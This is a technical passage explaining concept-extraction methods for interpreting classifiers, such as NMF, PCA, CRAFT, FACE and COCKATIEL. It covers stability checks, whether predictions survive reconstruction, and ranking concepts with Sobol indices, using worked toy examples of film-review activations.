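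The relative errors are large. If they are ratios of lengths, NMF's reconstruction misses about a third of the activations' squared size (0.57² ≈ 0.32). But in this formulation PCA provably has the smallest possible squared error for a given number of concepts, and NMF's relative error is only 0.03 higher than PCA's. Nearly all of the error therefore comes from using so few concepts, and very little from forbidding negative numbers.

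PCA is accurate, but its concepts change the most between subsets, every excerpt contains all of them to some degree, and its reconstructions can include negative values that the network never produces. Fel and colleagues add that PCA finds directions in which the activations vary, so it may miss a pattern that all the images share, such as the head in photographs of dogs. On the four toy excerpts, PCA in this formulation gives roughly (0.59, 0.51, 0.63) and (0.68, 0.10, −0.72). The first direction is a general level of activation and the second is a contrast between plot and camerawork. The factorisation is exact and unique apart from signs, but neither direction corresponds to something a reviewer wrote.

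On these numbers, the case for NMF over K-means is weaker than Fel and colleagues suggest. They call NMF a balance between PCA and K-means, yet on ResNet50 it ties with K-means in the last two columns and does worse on zeros and stability. On EfficientNetV2, another image network, NMF does better than both on the distance between distributions, at 0.38 against 0.46 for K-means and 0.47 for PCA. NMF also has a smaller error than K-means and can find several concepts in one excerpt. On the toy excerpts, K-means with two clusters groups mostly by how large the activations are, so it puts the pure complaint with the pure praise and the two mixed excerpts together. Its concept for the pure excerpts is their average, (1, 1, 1.5), which describes neither of them. This limitation would matter much less if every excerpt contained a single idea.

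Fel and colleagues show examples of sparse autoencoder concepts but give no scores for them. Sparse autoencoders usually have more concepts than there are activations, while NMF has far fewer. Sparse autoencoders are therefore better suited to cataloguing everything a model represents than to producing a short list for one class. The ambiguity described above also affects them. Squires and Ravikumar point to studies in which the same sparse autoencoder, trained on the same data from different random starts, produced very different concepts.

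### Single neurons as concepts

All of these methods assume that individual activations are not good concepts. For years, most researchers believed that a neuron, the unit that produces one activation, typically responds to several unrelated things. If that is wrong, factorisation may be unnecessary. In NMF, using neurons as concepts means setting r = p, U = A and W to the identity matrix. This is a valid non-negative factorisation with zero error, but it has hundreds or thousands of concepts instead of 20.

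In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable. A standard example of a muddled neuron, from the early image network InceptionV1, responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects pointed shapes. It also responds to pool tables but not to the face of a dobermann, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

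A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata worked on interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that this figure and the 90% figure aren't directly comparable, partly because they come from different models. For GPT-2 XL itself, Cammarata now estimates from a random sample of 500 neurons that about 70% have one main meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay is too generous about what counts as a single meaning. His objection is hard to dismiss, since "pointed shapes" could cover a great many objects. It also applies to NMF concepts, because people name them by looking for something the top excerpts have in common.

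Other evidence doesn't depend on naming. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a description of a language model's computation in terms of its MLP neurons is as sparse as one in terms of the concepts of sparse autoencoders. MLP layers apply an activation function to weighted sums of their inputs. Anthropic researchers reported in November 2026, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

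These results come from inside language models, and it is unclear how well they carry over to a classifier's last hidden layer. They seem most relevant to COCKATIEL's modified RoBERTa, where the activations come directly out of a ReLU. They seem less relevant to the marker token's final activations in an ordinary transformer, which combine the contributions of many layers. Even if each neuron represented a single concept, a person would still have a long list of neurons to interpret, and NMF could help by grouping those that are active together.

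The toy example shows why both descriptions can be useful. The outer two activations each belong to one concept, while the middle one rises with both. Someone who looked only at neurons would understand the outer two immediately but be puzzled by the middle one.

I would treat single neurons as a baseline.

Individual neurons require no choice of r and no starting values, and they are the same on every run. If removing the most influential neurons changes the class score about as efficiently as removing the most influential concepts, the factorisation has mainly produced a shorter list of items to inspect. Looking at the columns of W also helps, because a concept with nearly all its weight on one activation is essentially a single neuron.

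### Choosing the number of concepts

The reconstruction error can't determine the number of concepts, r, because the error of the best fit never rises as r grows. For the four toy excerpts, a single concept of roughly (0.59, 0.51, 0.63) leaves only 11% of the squared size unexplained, although it merges two distinct patterns, complaints about the plot and praise for the camerawork. Two concepts bring the error to zero. With three, the error is still zero, but the answer is ambiguous again, even though the data contain pure excerpts. The original two concepts plus any third one will fit, and so will the three single neurons.

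Published choices of the number of concepts are mostly conventions. Jourdan and colleagues tried 10 and 20 concepts on the beer reviews, and remark that changing the number takes only a few minutes on a GPU. CRAFT uses 25, and *FACE* adopts the same number from it. *FACE* also tests values from 5 to 50 on the image network ResNet-34 and three image datasets, measuring how strongly the classifier's accuracy changes when one removes the most important concepts or adds them back. On the two datasets with many classes, ImageNet and COCO, the scores improved sharply between 5 and 25 concepts and then levelled off.

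This makes 25 a sensible starting point for similar image networks. The evidence is weaker for CRAFT, because the test used *FACE*'s own objective rather than plain NMF. The test also didn't cover text, and a sentiment classifier with two classes may well need fewer concepts. Nor did it check whether people could still tell 25 concepts apart, or whether another run would produce the same 25.

### Checking that the concepts are stable

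Whether the concepts come back is easy to test, and the test is the best available protection against the ambiguity of NMF. Fel and colleagues did it in their 2023 comparison by extracting concepts from separate subsets of 1,000 images and matching them across subsets. The procedure for a given r could look like this:

1. Factorise the full matrix A about ten times from different random starting values.
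2. Split the original inputs into random subsets and factorise each one. All excerpts from the same review or photograph should stay in the same subset, so that the subsets are independent.
3. Scale every concept to length one and pair up the concepts of any two runs so that their total similarity is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.
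4. Record the similarity for each concept separately, as well as the average.

The two kinds of repetition detect different problems. If the concepts change between random starts on the same data, several factorisations fit about equally well, or the algorithm gets stuck in different local minima. If they change only between subsets, some patterns are probably too rare. A pattern that occurs in 1% of the excerpts appears about ten times in a subset of 1,000, which may be too few for it to get its own concept.

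This test only works if the starting values are random. Scikit-learn, the Python library with the most popular implementation of NMF, can instead derive them from a singular value decomposition (SVD), a calculation closely related to PCA. *FACE* also starts from a variant of this. Starting from an SVD is faster, but it gives nearly the same result every time, so the concepts look stable even if many others would fit just as well. One can use random starts for the test and the SVD start for the final factorisation.

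Runs with similar reconstruction errors can still produce different concepts, so checking whether runs agree requires comparing the concepts themselves. In *FACE*'s experiments with ResNet-34 on ImageNet, CRAFT's error varied by only 0.004 around an average of 0.451 over five runs. In the toy example with two excerpts, the error is exactly zero in every run, whichever concepts the factorisation finds.

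Concepts with a high cosine similarity can still differ in meaning. The similarity is 0.84 between the slow-plot concept (2, 1, 0) and its mixed replacement (4, 3, 3), and also between (0, 1, 3) and (2, 2, 3), yet the concepts in each pair would get different names and have quite different effects on the class score. Similarities between vectors without negative entries tend to be high because such vectors can never point in opposite directions. If the instability score of 0.14 for NMF on ResNet50 is one minus the cosine similarity, which would explain why lower is better, the average similarity was 0.86. Numbers from three dimensions don't transfer directly to the 2,048 activations of ResNet50, but an average of 0.86 would not prove that the concepts stayed the same. Comparing the top excerpts of matched concepts gives a better idea of what a particular similarity means.

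One can increase r until the reconstruction preserves the classifier's predictions well enough, stopping before many of the concepts fail to reappear across runs. If preserving the predictions requires more concepts than remain stable, shorter excerpts or more data may help. Otherwise it is better to name only the concepts that appear in nearly every run, and to report how much of the reconstruction depends on the others.

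## Checking that the classifier's predictions survive the factorisation

The concepts describe only the part of the activations A that NMF preserves, so they explain the classifier's predictions only if the classifier's head produces the same predictions from the reconstruction UWᵀ as from A.

### Two kinds of preserved accuracy

Jourdan and colleagues write that COCKATIEL explains a model without compromising its accuracy. That is true of the deployed classifier, because the explanation doesn't change it. Their beer-review classifier is 95.2% accurate and would be just as accurate if the concepts were useless.

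Only a measurement can show whether the head makes the same predictions from UWᵀ as from A, and Jourdan and colleagues report none. This matters for their importance scores, which they compute by multiplying the coefficients in U by random factors between 0 and 1 and passing the resulting activations to the head. Even when every factor is 1, the head receives UWᵀ rather than A.

Zhang and colleagues used two measures for this when they introduced ICE. For an input with activations a and reconstruction â, they are:

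- **Agreement:** the share of inputs for which the head picks the same top class from â as from a.
- **Relative score error:** the sum of |c(a) − c(â)| over all inputs, divided by the sum of |c(a)|, where c is the score of a single class.

They tested ResNet50 on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and on 200 bird species, with 5 to 50 concepts per class. Both measures improved with more concepts. PCA did best and clustering worst. NMF started close to PCA but fell further behind as they added concepts.

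Agreement between the original and reconstructed predictions can fall even when accuracy stays the same. Suppose a classifier is right about 90 of 100 reviews, and the reconstruction changes ten predictions, five from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. Accuracy is still 90%, but ten predictions now differ from the ones that need explaining.

### How a modest error changes a prediction

In the toy example, one excerpt that complains about the plot and praises the camerawork has activations (2, 2, 3). Suppose the head computes the score for "negative" with the weights (1, 0, −0.5) and predicts "negative" when the score is above zero. The excerpt then scores 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. A reconstruction of (2, 2, 4.2) would have a relative error of 0.29, about half of what Fel and colleagues measured for NMF on ResNet50, but its score would be 2 − 2.1 = −0.1, and the prediction would change. The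 reconstruction error counts all activations equally, so it would also be 0.29 if the middle activation were off by 1.2 instead, but the score would stay the same because the head gives that activation a weight of zero.

Those figures are invented, but an actual factorisation of the four toy excerpts has the same problem. With r = 1, the best fit misses only 11% of the squared size, but it changes one of the four predictions:

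| Excerpt | Score from a | Score from â | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complains about the plot | 2.00 | 0.47 | 1.53 |
| Praises the camerawork | −1.50 | 0.66 | −2.16 |
| Does both | 0.50 | 1.13 | −0.63 |
| Does both, but dwells on the plot | 2.50 | 1.60 | 0.90 |

The head now classifies the praise as negative. The last column comes from the residual, A − UWᵀ, which no concept accounts for. If e = a − â is the residual of one excerpt, and the head is linear with weights w and bias b, the score splits exactly into

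c(a) = w·â + w·e + b.

Zhang and colleagues use the same split in ICE. For the praise of the camerawork, the concept contributes 0.66 to the score and the residual contributes −2.16, so most of the prediction comes from what the explanation leaves out.

### How often predictions survive

*FACE* tests reconstructions on images that ResNet-34 had classified correctly, so any error must come from the reconstruction. For the class "train" in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the head gave the right answer for only 40% of CRAFT's reconstructions. For "English springer", a dog breed, CRAFT and ICE kept the right label, but the class probabilities shifted considerably.

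A result as bad as 40% seems to be rare. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, measured agreement on 500 ImageNet classes and on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes. (Bhusal is also one of FACE's developers.) They used 25 concepts per class:

| Network and images | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 99.7% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
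| ResNet50, Places365 | 99.5% | 94.7% | 99.4% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | not reported | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| MobileNetV3-Large, ImageNet | not reported | 83.9% | 85.6% |

An average of 97.6% over 500 classes can still include a few classes like "train". Both methods score poorly on MobileNetV3-Large, a network small enough for phones. Akash and colleagues suspect that the factorisation doesn't converge reliably on such compact networks.

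Even the high percentages are less reassuring than they look, because each factorisation covers a single class. Suppose the head is linear and "train" has the highest score for every image in a set. Averaging the images' activations also averages their scores, so "train" still has the highest score. Replacing every image's activations with this average would therefore give 100% agreement, even though it removes all differences between the images. CRAFT's concepts for "train" gave less than 100% agreement. Even 100% agreement within one class wouldn't show that the concepts capture anything about why one image is a clear case and another a borderline one.

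Agreement is a harder test when one set of concepts has to serve all classes. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) reports this test, which it calls "recovery accuracy", for seven language models and four datasets of news, film reviews and tweets. With 20 concepts, ICA preserved 99.5% of the predictions of BERT, which RoBERTa builds on, and 93.6% of those of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A standard sparse autoencoder preserved 97.4% and 88.9%. Llama's lower figures may not be due to its size, since the researchers fine-tuned BERT's weights but adapted Llama only by optimising its prompt. They did not test NMF, so the results make it plausible, but don't establish, that COCKATIEL's reconstructions preserve most predictions.

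The same experiments show that we can learn little about individual concepts from agreement. Removing a single ICA concept changed only 2.5% of BERT's predictions on average. HI-Concept, which trains its concepts to influence the output, preserved almost as many predictions (99.3%), but removing one of its concepts changed 29.7% of predictions on texts where that concept was active.

Agreement can also be high because the head relies on activations that the factorisation never replaced. Akash and colleagues tried their method, LAD, on a vision transformer. LAD learns only W, after fixing U in advance using a model that matches images to text. They replaced the activations of the image patches with reconstructions, but this network's head uses a separate marker token, which kept information from the original pass. The network repeated 98% of its predictions, and removing concepts changed almost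 nothing. Text classifiers often use a marker token too, so the check is informative only if the reconstruction replaces that token's activations.

Agreement doesn't test the importance scores either. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, gave a ResNet50 classifier a perfect set of concepts, taken from the head's weights, and then replaced the importance scores with random numbers. Agreement on the reconstructions stayed at 100% because its calculation doesn't use the importance scores.

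Their alternative, SURF, skips the reconstruction. It estimates each class score by multiplying every concept coefficient by the concept's importance for that class and adding the products. It then compares the estimates with the classifier's output over all classes. With five concepts per class, CRAFT's estimates had the right top class for 90.6% of the images, but the estimated probabilities differed from the real ones by 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. This can happen if the estimates are spread almost evenly over a hundred classes, with a slightly higher probability for the right one.

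This comparison puts CRAFT at a disadvantage because its Sobol indices are shares of variance and were not meant to be weights in a sum. SURF also applies each class's concepts to images of all the other classes, which they fit badly. But Kumar and Ahuja are right that checking only the top class is too coarse a test, because their estimates picked the correct class 97.5% of the time even with random importance scores.

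### Adding the predictions to the objective

FACE tries to prevent the problem by including the predictions in the factorisation. Let p be the class probabilities that the head computes from A, and q those it computes from UWᵀ. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q is from p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

It is zero when the two are equal. If a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 90% and the reconstruction lowers this to 60%, the KL divergence is about 0.23, although the prediction is the same. FACE adds this quantity to the NMF objective, averaged over the inputs, with a weight λ:

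minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ·KL(p‖q) over all U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0.

A result known as Pinsker's inequality turns the KL divergence into a limit on how much the probabilities can shift:

Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| ≤ √(2·KL(p‖q)).

In the example, the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 0.67. If the top class leads the runner-up by m, the top class can change only if the probabilities shift by at least m in total, so the prediction stays the same as long as the KL divergence is below m²/2. This limit is 0.32 for a lead of 0.8 but only 0.02 for a lead of 0.2, so borderline cases need a much closer match.

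*FACE* overstates the inequality by presenting it as a guarantee of faithfulness. The inequality holds for any reconstruction, including CRAFT's, and is useful only once someone has measured the KL divergence. It also applies only to the output, so it does not distinguish between sets of concepts that produce the same reconstruction.

With the penalty, the two steps of the alternating algorithm are no longer least-squares problems. FACE uses projected gradient descent instead:

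1. Calculate how the objective changes with each entry of U and W.
2. Move every entry a small step in the direction that lowers the objective.
3. Set any entry that has become negative to zero. For example, an entry of 0.10 that moves down by 0.15 ends up at 0 instead of −0.05.
4. Repeat until the objective hardly changes.

If the steps are small enough, the objective never rises, though the procedure may converge to a solution that isn't the best. For an ImageNet class with 1,500 images, the whole calculation took about half a minute on one GPU.

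*FACE* reports these averages over five runs, where lower is better throughout and MobileNetV2 is another small image network:

| Images and network | Error, ICE | Error, CRAFT | Error, FACE | KL, ICE | KL, CRAFT | KL, FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 0.296 | 0.451 | 0.497 | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 0.117 | 0.191 | 0.180 | 0.469 | 0.400 | 0.221 |
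| COCO, ResNet-34 | 0.308 | 0.457 | 0.462 | 0.596 | 0.600 | 0.458 |
| COCO, MobileNetV2 | 0.111 | 0.192 | 0.166 | 0.631 | 0.793 | 0.296 |

FACE has the lowest KL divergence in every row. Its lead over CRAFT is small for ResNet-34 on ImageNet and large for MobileNetV2 on COCO. ICE always reconstructs the activations best, so the closest fit to the activations did not give the closest match in the predictions. On ResNet-34, FACE's lower KL divergence comes with a higher reconstruction error than CRAFT's, by about 10% on ImageNet and 1% on COCO. FACE also kept all the correct predictions in the test where CRAFT kept 40% for "train", and it scored better than CRAFT when the researchers removed and added concepts.

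### How much the penalty contributes

These results don't show that the penalty caused the improvement. On MobileNetV2, FACE has a lower reconstruction error than CRAFT. This would be impossible if both methods factorised the same activations and found their best solutions, because plain NMF minimises only this error. CRAFT's factorisation probably stopped at a poor solution, so part of FACE's lead may come from better optimisation.

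The starting values alone can make a large difference. With the penalty present both times, FACE reached a KL divergence of 1.49 for the ImageNet class "golf" when it started from random values and 0.09 when it started from values derived from an SVD.

The researchers also varied λ for ResNet-34 on ImageNet:

| λ | Mean KL | Mean total shift in probabilities | Pinsker limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵ | 0.302 | 0.532 | 0.777 |
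| 0.1 | 0.420 | 0.713 | 0.916 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.781 | 0.976 |
| 10⁵ | 1.744 | 1.545 | 1.868 |

The KL divergence is 0.302 both at a penalty weight of 10⁻²⁵, where the penalty is practically absent, and at 10⁻⁵, the value that the researchers used for ImageNet when they varied the number of concepts. Larger weights increased the divergence. With perfect optimisation, a heavier penalty on the KL divergence could never increase it, so the rise again suggests a problem with the optimisation. The value of 0.302 is also higher than CRAFT's 0.240 in the main results, and *FACE* doesn't explain why it differs from the 0.220 reported there for an apparently identical set-up.

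Some evidence favours the penalty. When the researchers replaced it with the squared difference between class scores, the KL divergence rose from 0.220 to 0.315, so the choice of penalty seems to matter in at least some settings. Running FACE with the same starting values and optimiser but with λ = 0 would settle whether the penalty helps.

Raising λ above about 1,000 sharply lowered the scores for removing and adding concepts on ImageNet and COCO, and on ImageNet the classifier also made fewer correct predictions from the reconstructions. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits that the researchers reduced to four classes, values up to 10⁵ still helped. The researchers think it is harder to match the probabilities of hundreds of classes than those of four. λ needs tuning for each dataset, and when they tuned it they took into account the same measures they then used to compare FACE with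 other methods.

FACE penalises the KL divergence, which is also one of the test measures, so one would expect a low value even if its concepts were no better. The tests included only correctly classified images, which leaves out mistakes, and these are often borderline cases that a small shift can flip. All the networks were convolutional, and the developers say that applying FACE to transformers would not be straightforward, so it cannot readily replace the factorisation in COCKATIEL.

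FACE and CRAFT can give different explanations. For pictures of rabbits, CRAFT ranked the head first, while FACE ranked the fur on the body first. FACE's developers take this as a sign that CRAFT misrepresents the network, but the evidence doesn't show which is right. Nobody has tested whether people understand FACE's concepts as well as CRAFT's. I would measure the KL divergence for every factorisation, but I wouldn't yet assume that adding it to the objective gives better concepts.

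### What to report

The check is most informative on inputs that were not used in the factorisation, including ones that the classifier gets wrong. A useful report gives top-1 agreement for each class separately, since an average can hide a class like "train". It should also give the agreement that results from replacing every input's activations with the class average. If the two are equally high, agreement within the class is no evidence for the concepts, and the class scores are more informative. In a plot of the score from UWᵀ against the score from A, the class average puts all the points on a flat line, whereas good concepts should bring them close to the diagonal.

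It helps to report the median KL divergence and the divergence on the worst 5% of inputs, as well as the mean. It also helps to list separately the inputs whose top class changes, because the concepts cannot explain those predictions.

The residual should be measured both by its share of the activations' squared size and by its contribution to the class score, which for a linear head is w·e, where w is the class's weight vector and e is the residual. Both measurements are needed because a small residual can decide the prediction, while a large one may have no effect if the head gives its directions no weight. Adding the residual back to the reconstruction restores every prediction exactly, but it doesn't make the explanation more complete. Kumar and Ahuja object that ICE and two related methods match the class scores only by including such a remainder, which nobody can show to a user as a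 concept.

The importance ranking will not reveal a large residual. With a linear head, the residual adds a fixed amount to an excerpt's score however one changes the coefficients, so the variance and the Sobol indices stay the same however large the residual is. The excerpts with the largest residual contributions are therefore worth reading. If they have something in common, it is probably a missing concept, and a larger r may capture it.

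## Ranking the concepts with Sobol indices

Some concepts may have no effect on the predictions, even when the head makes the same predictions from UWᵀ as from A. NMF finds concepts that help rebuild the activations, and an activation can be large without affecting the class score. In the toy example, the head's weights for "negative" are (1, 0, −0.5), so the middle activation doesn't affect that score. Suppose many reviewers also mention the cinema where they saw the film, and these mentions form a third concept, (0, 4, 0). One unit of this concept accounts for about three times as much of the activations' squared size as one unit of the slow-plot concept (16 against 5), but removing it wouldn't change any score.

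Such concepts are hard to spot by inspection. For the class "chain saw", CRAFT found concepts that seem to show the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. The network may rely more on the jeans than on the blade, though most people would expect the opposite. Fel et al. and Jourdan et al. both warn of confirmation bias here, which is why they measure importance. Measuring importance doesn't require naming the concepts, so one can rank them before reading any excerpts.

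### Masking the concepts

For one input with concept coefficients u, the procedure is:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each concept, independently and with all values equally likely. These r numbers are the mask M.
2. Multiply each coefficient by its number. A 1 leaves the concept as it is, 0.5 halves it and 0 removes it.
3. Rebuild the activations from the masked coefficients, which gives (u ⊙ M)Wᵀ. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry.
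4. Run only the head on these activations and record its output Y, for example the class score.
5. Repeat this with many masks, and calculate how much of the variation in Y involves each concept.

For all inputs at once, the masked activations are (U ⊙ M)Wᵀ, where each concept's number multiplies its whole column of U.

The toy excerpt with activations (2, 2, 3) contains one unit each of the slow-plot concept (2, 1, 0) and the camerawork concept (0, 1, 3). If the mask is (0.5, 0.2), the activations become (1, 0.7, 0.6) and the score changes from 0.5 to 0.7. For any mask, the score is

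Y = 2M₁ − 1.5M₂.

Engineers and economists use this kind of sensitivity analysis to find which inputs of a complicated model make its output vary. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, applied it to image classifiers by masking regions of the picture. They explain that masking one region at a time isn't enough, because covering one eye or the mouth may hardly affect whether a face is recognised, while covering both may affect it a great deal. Random masks change all the regions at once, so they include such combinations. CRAFT and COCKATIEL mask concepts instead of regions, which takes much less computation because only the head has to run again.

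### Splitting up the variance

The variance V(Y) is the average squared distance of Y from its mean. To divide it among the concepts, one first writes Y as a sum of terms that each depend on a different group of masks. This is the Sobol–Hoeffding decomposition:

Y = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(Mᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(Mᵢ, Mⱼ) + … + f₁…ᵣ(M₁, …, Mᵣ).

The constant f₀ is the mean of Y. Each fᵢ is the effect of one mask alone, each fᵢⱼ is the effect of two masks together beyond their separate effects, and so on up to the term for all r masks.

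The decomposition is unique if the masks are independent and every term averages to zero over each of its own masks. (The papers on CRAFT and COCKATIEL require only that the terms be uncorrelated with one another, which is too weak. If Y = M₁M₂, one could then put all the variation into the pair term and set the two single terms to zero.) The terms are then uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

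V(Y) = Σ V(fᵢ) + Σ V(fᵢⱼ) + … + V(f₁…ᵣ).

Each term's share of V(Y) is a Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, and the indices sum to 1. With 20 concepts there are more than a million terms, too many to look at, so people use two summaries for each concept.

The first-order index is the share of the variance that comes from concept i alone:

Sᵢ = V(fᵢ) / V(Y) = V(E(Y | Mᵢ)) / V(Y).

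Here E(Y | Mᵢ) is the average output when Mᵢ is fixed and all the other masks vary. If this average changes a lot with the value of Mᵢ, the index is high.

The total index adds up the shares of all terms that contain concept i, alone or with others:

Tᵢ = E(V(Y | M₋ᵢ)) / V(Y),

where M₋ᵢ stands for all masks except Mᵢ. To calculate it, one freezes the other masks, varies only Mᵢ, notes the variance of Y, and averages this variance over many settings of the frozen masks. CRAFT and COCKATIEL rank concepts by this index.

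The total index is never smaller than the first-order index, and the two are equal if the concept doesn't interact with any other. A gap between them means the concept's effect depends on what else is present. In a cat photograph that Fel and colleagues analysed, the tufted tips of the ears were important to the network, but only if an eye was present too. The gap doesn't show which other concept is involved. Identifying it requires the index of the pair. *Sensitivity analysis using Sobol’ indices*, a documentation page for the OpenTURNS statistics library, defines this index as the part of the variance explained by the interaction of two variables.

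### A product and a sum

Suppose that the head responds only when two concepts are present together, so that Y = M₁M₂. The mean of Y is ¼, and the decomposition is:

| Term | Formula | Variance | Share of V(Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 alone | M₁/2 − ¼ | 3/144 | 3/7 |
| Concept 2 alone | M₂/2 − ¼ | 3/144 | 3/7 |
| Interaction | (M₁ − ½)(M₂ − ½) | 1/144 | 1/7 |
| Sum | M₁M₂ − ¼ | 7/144 | 1 |

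Each total index is 3/7 + 1/7 = 4/7. They sum to 8/7 because the interaction counts towards both concepts. Total indices are therefore not shares of a whole, and a pie chart of them would be misleading.

The interaction is surprisingly small for an output that is zero whenever either concept is missing. This is because the masks can take any value between 0 and 1, and when one is around ½, the output still rises steadily with the other. How much the concepts seem to interact therefore depends partly on the masks. If the masks could only be 0 or 1, both first-order indices and the interaction index would each be 1/3.

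The toy excerpt is simpler because its score, Y = 2M₁ − 1.5M₂, is a sum of separate contributions from the two concepts, so each concept's first-order and total indices are equal. A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the slow-plot concept contributes 2²/12 to the variance of Y and the camerawork concept contributes 1.5²/12. Their indices are 4/6.25 = 0.64 and 2.25/6.25 = 0.36. The camerawork concept has a positive index even though it lowers the score, because squaring removes the sign.

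The same calculation works for every linear head. If concept j adds kⱼ to the class score of an input, then

Sⱼ = Tⱼ = kⱼ² / Σ k²,

where the sum runs over all concepts. This formula is exact and requires no random masks. It covers COCKATIEL's RoBERTa classifiers, because only a linear map follows the layer that Jourdan and colleagues factorise. In her doctoral thesis, Jourdan (2024), in *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, specifies that Y is the score of the class under study rather than its probability, so the output is linear in the masks. The sampling in COCKATIEL then only approximates numbers that one could calculate directly, and there are no interactions for the total index to capture.

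The formula also exaggerates differences in size between contributions. The sizes of the contributions 2 and −1.5 are in the ratio 4 to 3, but their indices are in the ratio 16 to 9.

### Estimating the indices by sampling

Heads with a hidden layer, or cuts further from the output, need sampling. CRAFT and COCKATIEL use the Jansen estimator, which relies on a simple fact: if one draws two independent values of a random quantity, half their expected squared difference equals the quantity's variance. To find the variance due to one mask, one can therefore redraw that mask, keep all the others and compare the outputs:

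1. Draw two sets of N masks, here called P and Q.
2. Run the head with every mask in P, which gives the outputs y₁, …, y_N.
3. For concept i, replace the i-th number of every mask in P by the i-th number of the corresponding mask in Q. Run the head again, which gives the outputs y₁⁽ⁱ⁾, …, y_N⁽ⁱ⁾.
4. Estimate the total index as

Tᵢ ≈ (1/2N) Σ (yₖ − yₖ⁽ⁱ⁾)² / V(Y),

with V(Y) estimated from the outputs in step 2.

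For the toy excerpt, one pair of masks could be (0.2, 0.6) from P and (0.8, 0.3) from Q. The first mask gives a score of −0.5. Changing only its slow-plot number to 0.8 gives 0.7, and half the squared difference is 0.72. Changing only its camerawork number to 0.3 gives −0.05, and half the squared difference is 0.10. The correct variances are 0.33 and 0.19, so a single pair gives poor estimates, but the average over many pairs approaches the correct values.

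The estimator needs N(r + 1) evaluations of the head for each input, and N more if the first-order indices are also wanted. With 20 concepts and N = 32, that is 672 evaluations per input, or 336,000 for 500 inputs. For a linear head with 768 activations, these take roughly 5 billion multiplications in total, including the reconstruction. Running a single long review through the whole of RoBERTa takes several times as many. Masking words instead of concepts would require a full RoBERTa run for every mask.

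The number of evaluations needed also depends on how one chooses the masks. Random points cluster and leave gaps. If one divides the range from 0 to 1 into eight equal sections and draws eight random numbers from it, almost three sections stay empty on average. A quasi-random sequence fills the gaps systematically. The Sobol sequence, which CRAFT uses, begins with 0, ½, ¾, ¼, ⅜, ⅞, ⅝ and ⅛ in its first dimension, so every section gets exactly one point.

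The typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N with random masks, so halving it takes four times as many masks. Quasi-random masks can make it shrink almost in proportion to 1/N if the output varies smoothly. This advantage is less certain with many concepts, because a few dozen points can't fill a space of 40 dimensions (20 each for P and Q), but it tends to persist if the output is close to a sum of separate effects, as it is for a nearly linear head. For image regions, Fel and colleagues report explanations at least as good as those of earlier black-box methods, with about half as many runs of the network.

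P and Q have to come from different dimensions of one sequence, because if both use the same dimensions, they are identical and every index is zero. Repeating the estimate with a differently randomised sequence is also worthwhile, because concepts that change places are too close to rank.

### From single inputs to a class

A Sobol index describes one input, but users usually want a ranking for a whole class. In the craft-xai package from Fel and colleagues, the function that estimates importance takes a set of images and the number of the class whose score the user wants to explain. The example code passes it full images, although the concepts come from crops. Xplique, a toolbox from DEEL, the research project in which CRAFT originated, also includes the method. Its example calls the function without any images, so Xplique has to use what it stored when it extracted the concepts. Two users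 could therefore get different rankings for the same concepts if they rank them on different inputs.

The usual way to combine the results is to average each concept's index over the inputs, as Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, describe it. For the four toy excerpts, this gives:

| Excerpt | Slow plot | Camerawork | Variance of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complains about the plot | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
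| Praises the camerawork | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Does both | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Does both, but dwells on the plot | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1.52 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.37 | |

The average gives every excerpt the same weight, including those whose score hardly varies. Adding up the variances over all four excerpts before dividing gives 0.78 for the slow-plot concept and 0.22 for the camerawork concept. Both results are valid, but the plain average describes the typical excerpt, while the pooled version describes where most of the variation in the scores comes from.

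A concept that is rare but decisive can also have a low average index. A concept with an index of 0.9 in 5% of the inputs and 0 in the rest has the same average as one with an index of 0.045 everywhere. The first may be more interesting, for example if it explains a group of mistakes, so it helps to report the highest indices as well as the mean. Inputs in which all coefficients are zero need separate treatment, because their variance is zero and the index is undefined.

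### The results for film reviews

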